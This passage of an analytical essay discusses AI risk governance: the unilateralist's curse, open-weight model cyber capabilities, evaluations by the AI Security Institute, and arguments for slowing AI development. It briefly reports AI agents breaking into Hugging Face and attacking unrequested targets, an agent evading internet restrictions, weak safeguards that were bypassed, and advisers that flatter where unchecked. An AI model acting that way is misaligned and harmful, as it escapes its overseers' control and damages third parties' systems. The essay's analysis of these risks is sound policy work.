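Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done so but hadn't. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. The case of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, is harder to judge. Its staff worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions and published the mechanism in the late 1970s. Probably only four governments knew the secret, and each had kept it. The staff accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb, but thought secrecy was worse because it kept nuclear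 policy in the hands of a small elite.

### People who want to cause harm

Better judgment would prevent some of these errors, but it wouldn't stop people who want to cause harm. People were lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a history in which anyone could have made one from common materials. Governments might have banned the relevant physics research, but other scientists would have repeated the discovery or leaked it. Even in his optimistic version of this history, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance.

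Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless people greatly improve how they police and govern the world. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. He calls the present world "semi-anarchic" because states can't reliably stop every small group from breaking the law, no authority can reliably settle disputes between states, and people have very different motives. Some people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

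Suppose one person in ten million belongs to this residual. If only 1,000 people can build a weapon of mass destruction, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.01%. If a million people can build one, the chance is about 10%, and if 100 million can, it is almost certain. This calculation assumes that people with the skill are as likely to be murderous as anyone else. They may be less likely, since few people who want to kill strangers first spend ten years training as scientists, but an AI system that replaced the training would also remove that filter.

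Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, according to a summary of his *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018). There is some historical support for his view. No terrorist attack since 11 September 2001 has killed as many people as the attacks of that day, so people with both the will and the means seem to be very rare. This is less reassuring about a future in which many more people have the means.

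### How far behind open-weight models are

AI could spread dangerous abilities through open-weight models. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. It permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights, and users can often remove the refusals it trained into the model.

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models lagged the best models of any kind by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better on its index of many tests. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must have the higher score. The true lag may be longer, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the index omits models that companies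 haven't released.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, made a similar comparison for cyber skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models that performed about as well. Later estimates for GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August, include one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reported in The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, and one in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

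| Source of estimate | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 show how much the estimated lag depends on the tests. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, in a simulated attack on a company's network. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading US models reached step 28.5. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra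 completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment that was not identical.

Each developer can decide alone to publish a model's parameters, so the curse applies to releasing a model as well as to using it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese developers were making their open-weight models better at cyber tasks while some US companies slowed their releases over security risks. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's parameters by two weeks while selected partners tested its safety. But Irregular found that the model refused none of the offensive tasks it was given, and Anthropic found that fairly simple techniques could get around its safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Irregular's result also suggests that the safeguards were weak. Other developers can't recall a model that Z.ai has published, however cautious they are.

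### What AI can do in a cyberattack

AISI has repeatedly revised its estimates of AI's cyber skills upwards. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, significantly exceeded even that trend.

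In December AISI published results from its hardest test so far, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the test took five months to build and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. Many people could afford that, though few could have paid a team of experts to do the same work.

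The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and some standard protections were off. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was small and had no real users. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. But AISI regards the result as a minimum, because larger budgets, better tools or human guidance could improve it.

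OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, one could match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns against relying on this kind of extrapolation, because past lags don't show that open-weight developers will be able to reproduce the latest jumps in cyber skill.

According to *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models*, from the British security think tank RUSI, most publicly recorded criminal use of AI so far has involved closed models. This is weaker evidence for the safety of open-weight models than it seems, because a company can detect and report misuse of a model on its own servers but can't see what people do with a downloaded copy. Criminal use of open-weight models could therefore be common without appearing in the public record.

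### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

Biological weapons could kill far more people than most cyberattacks, but the best direct evidence about novices is more reassuring. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt biology tasks related to work with viruses. About half could use AI models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the AI group completed the core series of tasks, the trial's main measure, compared with 7% of the internet-only group, and chance could easily explain the difference.

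Those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, the trial could have missed even a large effect of AI in either direction. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, and in a later analysis that combined them, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was about 0.7 to 2.6 times, so AI may have had no effect.

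The participants used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. They were also novices, so the result is weak evidence about experts. An experienced biologist may already have the practical skills the novices lacked and need help only with a difficult technical question. AI may be much better at giving that kind of help.

### Skill and materials

The trial supports the reply that lack of information was never the main obstacle for most attackers. Even with perfect instructions from an AI, someone may lack the manual skill to follow them, contaminate every sample, or fail to obtain the materials.

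AI could make an attack more likely to succeed even if it helps with only some of the steps. Suppose a project has five steps, each with an independent 30% chance of success, so the whole project succeeds about 0.24% of the time. If AI raises the chance to 90% on two of the steps, the project succeeds about 2.2% of the time. Almost every attempt still fails, but success is nine times as likely, which matters if thousands of people try. But if one step is impossible without a material that the attacker can't get, help with the other steps makes no difference.

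This gives governments a reason to guard materials and equipment that a chatbot can't supply. Such controls protect less against cyberattacks, which require little more than a computer and a connection to the target.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same models to find faults in their own systems. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China's approach to AI* that the security company Tenzai used Z.ai's open-weight models to win a three-month contest to find weaknesses in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. The experts Metz describes expect more attacks soon but think better defences will balance the risk over time.

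Defenders benefit from searching for flaws before attackers do. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and its developer uses AI to find and fix 95. An attacker who has an independent 20% chance of finding each of the five remaining flaws has a 67% chance of finding at least one. But an attacker who uses the same model as the developer will mostly look where the developer has already looked. If that lowers the chance to 2% per flaw, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 10%.

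Defenders have this opportunity in the months before open-weight models catch up, a lag that AISI describes as time to prepare. A large software company may need only weeks to repair its main products, but a hospital may need years to replace a scanner whose manufacturer no longer updates it. Publishing a repair can also reveal to attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 could turn fixes to the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. The period for preparation also starts again with each new generation of models, so a defender who needs a year may still be fixing the flaws that the last generation made easy to find when the next generation exposes more.

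Defence in biology is often slower than attack. A software company can send a fix to a billion devices in a day, but governments need months to make and distribute a vaccine even when everything goes well.

### Deferring to the group

The unilateralist's curse has a remedy if people know they are subject to it. Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who care about the common good become less willing to act alone. They might share their evidence before deciding, though this could spread the information that worries them. They might also demand a larger benefit before acting, because if nobody else has gone ahead, their own estimate is probably too high.

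In one version of the model, four people do best if each acts only when the benefit looks greater than one standard deviation. The chance that someone does something harmful by one standard deviation then falls from about 50% to 9%. The chance that someone does something beneficial by the same amount is still 94%.

People who disagree about the benefit can also agree on how to decide. If five people take a majority vote, the chance of the harmful act falls from 58% to 3%. Letting one person decide, even one chosen arbitrarily, such as the tallest, reduces it to 16%, because only that person's error would matter. Scientists have deferred to one another in practice. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. They kept to the agreement until a conference in February 1975 produced guidelines for doing the work safely.

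Deference can also prevent good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was, even though most colleagues with access presumably thought the papers should stay secret. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that their principle would have improved history, since mavericks often started what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have been so deferential that more independent action did them good.

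The historical record is a better guide to whistleblowing than to weapons, because a hundred good leaks can outweigh one bad one, but no number of useful discoveries would make up for one that destroyed civilisation. People can also defer too much. If an act needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic person decides, so a group of five would approve an act that is beneficial by one standard deviation only 42% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give UN Security Council vetoes as an example.

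Voluntary deference does not stop malicious actors, and companies may abandon it if waiting lets their rivals profit. Companies also disagree about who should have a vote. Five AI developers might agree to publish a dangerous model even though most of the people it endangers would object.

### Restricting access or spreading it

Restricting access to dangerous capabilities leaves them with a few companies and governments, which increases the risk that leaders won't have to listen to anyone. Wider access to these capabilities weakens those leaders but increases the number of people who can do harm alone.

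Bostrom suggests restrictions on biology, such as licensing amateurs, checking the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for customers instead of selling everyone the machines. He thinks full protection against a weapon anyone could make would require real-time worldwide surveillance, perhaps in place before the weapon was invented. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their most powerful models on servers where they can control who uses them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports a warning from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models with leading cyber skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI would also gain customers if governments restricted such models. According to the newsletter, early tests of other open-weight models suggest that the alarm may exceed the threat.

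Supporters of open access want developers to keep publishing capable models. A hospital can run a published model without sending patients' records to another company, and no provider can change or withdraw it. Researchers can study the inner workings of published models, including for safety, and defenders who can't afford the leading closed models can use them. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with the closed models and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which got less far. Hanson's warning about relying too heavily on strong governance also supports open access, because a government able to watch everyone closely enough to stop any terrorist could use the same system to stop its opponents.

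AISI takes a position between the two. It recognises the benefits of open-weight models and recommends that developers combine safeguards in training, auditing and access. RUSI wants the UK to clarify how its investigatory powers apply to these models before criminals use them routinely. Developers can also give defenders early access to a powerful model and release it more widely once the defenders have repaired the worst flaws, as Z.ai briefly tried to do.

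The conflict is smaller if several institutions share control and none can act alone. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, five institutions that decide by majority vote are less likely to do the harmful act than a single institution, and they still approve an equally beneficial act 97% of the time. So sharing power can be safer than concentrating it, provided that people decide together and can't each act independently. This could work for an AI model on guarded servers, but not for one that anyone can download.

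Someone would still have to choose the institutions and decide who gets access. A security company in Nairobi that needed a restricted model to protect local banks might have to ask a developer in San Francisco, which could refuse without giving a reason. Meanwhile, the attackers might be using an open-weight model without needing anyone's permission.

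## Waiting, delegating to AI, and slowing development as replies

People could postpone the hardest decisions until AI can help, if it becomes wiser than they are. They could also rely on its judgment sooner, or slow its development to give people and institutions time to catch up. These proposals apply to all the reasons for expecting AI to widen the gap, and they are compatible with one another.

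### Leaving hard decisions until later

Postponing work is sometimes sensible. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of drug discovery. If AI will soon discover drugs far faster, chemists who search by hand today will add little to what AI finds a few years later. Some people extend this reasoning to almost every problem. They argue that if developers can't make very capable AI safe, other problems won't matter, and if developers can, the AI will solve them.

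MacAskill and Moorhouse think this reasoning fails when a problem arrives before AI that can solve it. AI may become good at misleading voters before anyone can rely on it to protect public debate. A president or company head might also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country, and a wiser AI developed later would work for whoever had taken power. If training keeps favouring skills that a computer can mark, AI may also help people design weapons before it can advise them well on whether to build any.

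Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will benefit. Suppose two countries each have an even chance of being first to build AI that brings overwhelming power, and they consider a treaty under which the winner leaves the loser 20% of the world's resources. If each country values resources by their square root, so that the first share matters most, the treaty is worth 0.67 to each and an open race 0.5, so both should sign. Once one has won, it would refuse, because keeping everything is worth 1 to it and sharing only 0.89. Even before then, a country that puts its chance of winning above about 81% does better without the treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same argument with simpler numbers, and concede that it would be very hard to make the promise to share credible.

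Other preparations take years however capable AI becomes. Voters and shareholders choose leaders for years at a time, so many of the people in charge when AI becomes very powerful will have won their positions beforehand. They will also depend on what they already know, since they will have little time to learn once events speed up. But MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that shapes what people want, because they expect both to arrive late.

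### Lock-in and the long reflection

Postponing a decision helps only if people can still make it later. Lock-in prevents them from doing so, sometimes without anyone intending it. For example, the last significant international agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years, although private companies now do much of the launching.

Settling other stars is a more extreme case. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take, as a theoretical minimum, less than a minute of the Sun's energy output, though nobody yet knows how to build such probes. They also think that whoever settled a star system could defend it fairly easily. If so, the first country to send probes could permanently decide who owns much of the reachable universe before anyone had worked out a fair way to divide it. They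 suggest a temporary international agreement not to send probes beyond the Solar System, so that AI could help people think about the question first.

The long reflection, which the philosopher Toby Ord describes in *The Precipice* (2020), is a much more ambitious plan of this kind. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a very low level. It would then take as long as it needed to work out what kind of future would be best, and avoid irreversible steps until it had done so. Wei Dai has a similar idea, which is to halt technological progress for thousands or millions of years of thought.

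The loss from such a delay would be small compared with what is at stake. If humanity could last a billion years, a thousand years of reflection would take up a millionth of that time. But keeping the decision open for so long would be difficult. Someone would have to stop every country and company from acting early, and an authority strong enough to do that could lock in its own values. People might also still disagree after a thousand years, as philosophers do on most of their big questions, though they could at least rule out some bad options.

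Postponement would help most with the philosophical questions, many of which people could leave open for generations if they avoided irreversible steps. It does little about the shortage of time, because a government facing a new weapon or a cyberattack has to respond before wiser AI exists. It also depends on everyone waiting, and a terrorist wouldn't wait, nor would a leader who hoped to take power before anyone could prevent it.

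### Recognising good advice

People could instead delegate more judgment to AI now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to forecast better than the best human forecasters, predict a policy's effects before a government adopts it, and point out both factual errors and manipulation in arguments. They also hope AI could help rivals reach agreements. Negotiators often hide facts that would make a deal possible, because revealing them would weaken their position. Two AI negotiators could share everything with each other, report only the agreed terms, and forget the rest. These are mostly predictions, though the Habermas Machine's results with small groups are some evidence that AI can help people agree.

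People can check a forecast once the event happens, but they can't check much of the advice they need most. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could earn trust by answering questions whose answers people can later verify, and that this trust might extend to more controversial questions. Such a record would be good evidence of ability, but weaker evidence of how an adviser behaves where nobody can check. An adviser that is equally good on all questions would have the same record as one that has learned to be accurate where people check and to please them elsewhere, so more correct forecasts wouldn't help officials tell the two apart.

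Officials might learn more by asking AI advisers questions that only seem impossible to check. They could describe a past diplomatic crisis, ask what the other government would have accepted, and compare the answer with secret records of what its leaders had decided. They could also consult AI advisers from several developers and examine any disagreements. Neither method would help much with moral questions, since no archive contains the answers.

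MacAskill and Moorhouse expect competition to favour honest and reliable models because they assume users will prefer them. But people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the flattering model. A government might test its AI advisers more carefully than an ordinary customer would, but ministers also like advisers who agree with them.

### Whether leaders would listen

Officials could already get better advice by listening to impartial experts. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology instead, and might treat AI the same way.

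Suppose a minister has to choose between two options and picks the right one 60% of the time, while her AI adviser independently picks the right one 90% of the time. If she always follows the AI, she is right 90% of the time. If she follows it in half the cases where they disagree, she is right 75% of the time. If she follows it only when it agrees with her, she is still right 60% of the time, though she may feel more confident.

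Government rules can keep leaders from getting AI advice they want. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote their paper in March 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models. MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to change the rules and train staff early, because a delay of a few months could matter a great deal when AI is advancing quickly.

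Developers would also influence decisions by how they train AI advisers. For example, they could train a model to help a politician win at any cost or to refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what a model should do if its developer tells it to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president then orders something that may violate the Constitution. Whoever decided this for a widely used model would gain influence over every government that used it.

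Delegating to AI would help most where institutions are slow because they lack staff or expertise. A regulator with 36 evaluators could use AI to read thousands of pages of test results before a deadline. But officials who let AI make more of their decisions would get less practice at judging for themselves. If most governments used the same few models, a few companies would influence nearly every important decision. Better AI advice also would not restrain people who want to cause harm.

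### Slowing down when rivals might not

Slowing AI development would limit the growth of power directly. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith argues that developers need time at each stage to make sure the next generation of AI will be safe. AI can do much of this work, but the work will still take time. He thinks people who reject any slowdown, while admitting that survival might require one, are in effect planning to die if it does.

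Slowing development is difficult because anyone who slows down may lose to a rival who doesn't. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks the situation may be more like a "stag hunt", in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In his example, a country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it is first to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), 60% if its rival is first, and 10% if neither rushes.

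Suppose the country assigns a value of 1 to a future it leads, 0.65 to a shared future, 0.3 to a future its rival leads, and 0 to extinction. If both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table gives the country's expected value for each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Country rushes | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The country does best by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or rushes. Each side's expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, and Carlsmith warns against assuming the other side will cheat. But cooperation is fragile. If the country valued a shared future at only 0.5, holding back would be worth 0.45, and the country would rush whatever its rival did. Carlsmith acknowledges that a leader who doesn't believe in the risk would probably rush too.

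### What AI companies did in 2026

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires more safeguards as models become more capable. In February the company removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A company that expected its rivals to rush would have reason to make this change.

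Security failures then led companies to pause anyway. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to stop training, according to Axios. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of the reinforcement learning for its latest models. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause all other training and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

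By December the UK's AI Security Institute had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company had evidently not stopped for long. The pauses show that a leading company can stop some of its work for weeks. But the companies mainly used them to repair their own security, and Carlsmith has in mind a delay of years across the whole industry.

On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind, according to Fortune (2026). The letter, which Zvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, warns that AI research could speed up beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone. The signatories asked the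 US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the signatories did not ask for a slowdown and disagreed with one another. OpenAI supported the aim but, in a statement Zvi quotes, placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Employees who disagree about whether to slow down can still agree that someone should be able to, which probably explains why so many signed.

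### Amodei's plan and the responses

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that companies had to slow AI development now. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He changed his mind because AI was speeding up AI research and because the agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

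Training would continue under his plan, but each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, with access like an employee's, to verify its promises. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with governments helping because some of these agreements raise legal problems. Democratic governments would also seek agreements with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted to restrict chip sales to China so that it would not overtake the United States during a slowdown. Chinese officials could reasonably see such a plan as a way to keep China behind.

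Altman agreed that developers needed to pace AI, and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, endorsed the essay but, according to Outlook India, thought companies were more likely to withhold new capabilities from the public than to slow their research. Withholding them would protect people from dangerous products but also widen the gap between the models insiders use and those outsiders can examine. Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns on its own.

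President Trump refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". It also quotes the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, which accused Amodei of trying to preserve an American monopoly. If both governments think of AI mainly as a contest, neither has much reason to hold back, even if the other does.

The employees had asked the government to make a slowdown possible, but that month state lawmakers behind three AI safety laws called on the companies to coordinate. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they wrote that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

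### The first deliberate delay

Anthropic has since slowed some of its own work, though no new incident forced it to. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that outside evaluators had begun working with the company, and he proposed principles for a law on the most advanced AI. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

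He also wants to slow recursive acceleration by law. A company with a much more capable new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop later models, except for safety work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Anthropic's own voluntary wait is only 14 days.

A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as research gets faster. If a company needs six months to develop each new model, a 14-day wait adds about 8% to that time and a 90-day wait adds about 50%. If AI reduced the six months to one, the 90-day wait would make each generation take four months. However fast research became, a 90-day wait would limit the company to about four generations a year, compared with about 26 under a 14-day wait. But because the rule would cover only much more capable models, a company might avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

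Amodei would also let regulators block models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. He has not proposed specific levels, so it is hard to say how much this would slow developers. According to Parekh, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Investors apparently didn't expect the delay to cost the company much, or thought a law would hold back its rivals as well.

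Critics want more than the slowdown Amodei has called for. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects to Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front so that other companies copy its safety practices, because staying there also encourages them to race. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks a leading company has more influence. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning superintelligence permanently. Amodei calls stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

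### How long a delay would be worth having

Delay also postpones whatever good AI would do. Carlsmith describes a 2026 analysis in which Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today. If safe superintelligence would greatly extend their lives, those who die during each year of waiting miss that benefit. Even a very high risk from AI doesn't by itself justify a long wait, because waiting helps only while it reduces the risk quickly enough. Bostrom concludes that a delay of more than a few years would rarely benefit people alive today.

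Carlsmith thinks that Bostrom overestimates how many people die each year, and that future generations should matter a great deal. For humanity as a whole, the main downside of waiting is the risk that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. He puts that risk at roughly 0.1% a year.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence starts at 20%, and each year of safety research removes a fifth of what remains. The risk falls by 4 percentage points in the first year, 3.2 in the second, and so on. Suppose also that safe superintelligence would completely end the other deaths and dangers. Waiting another year is then worthwhile, roughly, as long as it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the risk people face from those other dangers during that year.

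| Cost of waiting | Yearly cost | Worthwhile delay |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of people alive today, at Bostrom's rate | 2.5% | 3 years |
| Deaths of people alive today, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.75% | 8 years |
| Another catastrophe destroys civilisation, at Carlsmith's rate | 0.1% | 17 years |

The figures for the starting risk and the speed of safety research are invented. If a year of research removed only 1% of the risk, neither estimate of deaths would justify any delay. Carlsmith thinks a delay of a few years would probably be worthwhile, and perhaps one of many more.

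He also argues against demanding near-certainty before development resumes. In the example, the risk after 17 years is about 0.45%, and waiting longer to persuade the last doubters would add more danger than it removed. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter with over 50,000 signatures that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. Supporters of the ban could reply that companies would exploit any weaker standard to resume too soon.

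### Whether restraint would last, and who would control it

An international limit would be easiest to enforce on computing power, because the most advanced chips come from a few companies and large data centres are hard to hide. Better algorithms would gradually weaken the limit. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow algorithmic progress, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but governments would find it hard to tell whether it had.

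To be confident that nobody was improving algorithms in secret, governments might need surveillance that Carlsmith finds frightening in itself. He thinks limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years but doubts that governments could sustain them for decades.

Restarting development safely may be as difficult as stopping it. Within one country, a regulator can examine a company's secret methods and decide whether its next model is safe enough, without passing those methods to competitors. An international body would need inspectors whom both the United States and China trusted. If either country suspected the inspectors of spying, it would refuse to show them its methods, and the inspectors couldn't judge whether its model was safe.

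One way around this is to put all advanced development into a single international project, or to let one country enforce the limits on everyone else. Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that such arrangements would concentrate power dangerously. He also takes seriously the possibility that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian governments. An unrestrained race could concentrate power too, so a slowdown could reduce or increase that danger, depending on who ran it.

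### What people would do with the time

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on AI safety. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, said in a lecture quoted by To Vima that recursive self-improvement might arrive within two years, so a two-year delay could double the time available. Carlsmith would use the extra time mainly for safety research by AI, because human researchers are scarce and slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt AI development, would instead use it to make people more intelligent. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing that to take more than a decade.

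MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest that developers could make some software improvements earlier, which conflicts with an immediate slowdown. Fewer improvements would then remain when AI took over AI research, so the fastest period of progress would be less extreme. People would also have AI advisers for longer before the hardest decisions arrived. But this could go badly wrong if the early improvements started the rapid period sooner than expected.

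Most of these plans would make AI safer without making people wiser. Amodei says more time would also allow more public deliberation, but it wouldn't guarantee any. Governments can also let the time pass without acting, as Britain's has with its promised AI rules.

A slowdown would help most with problems caused by speed. It would leave more time for each decision, let laws catch up with the models they govern, and weaken the loop in which AI improves AI. It would also give philosophers longer to work on questions about AI minds, though a few years is a short time for philosophical work. But companies would still have commercial reasons to train checkable skills first, students would still let chatbots write their essays, and nobody could recall open-weight models already downloaded. A two-year delay would give a hospital time to replace its vulnerable scanners before attackers had better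 AI, but the hospital would still need to fund the replacements.
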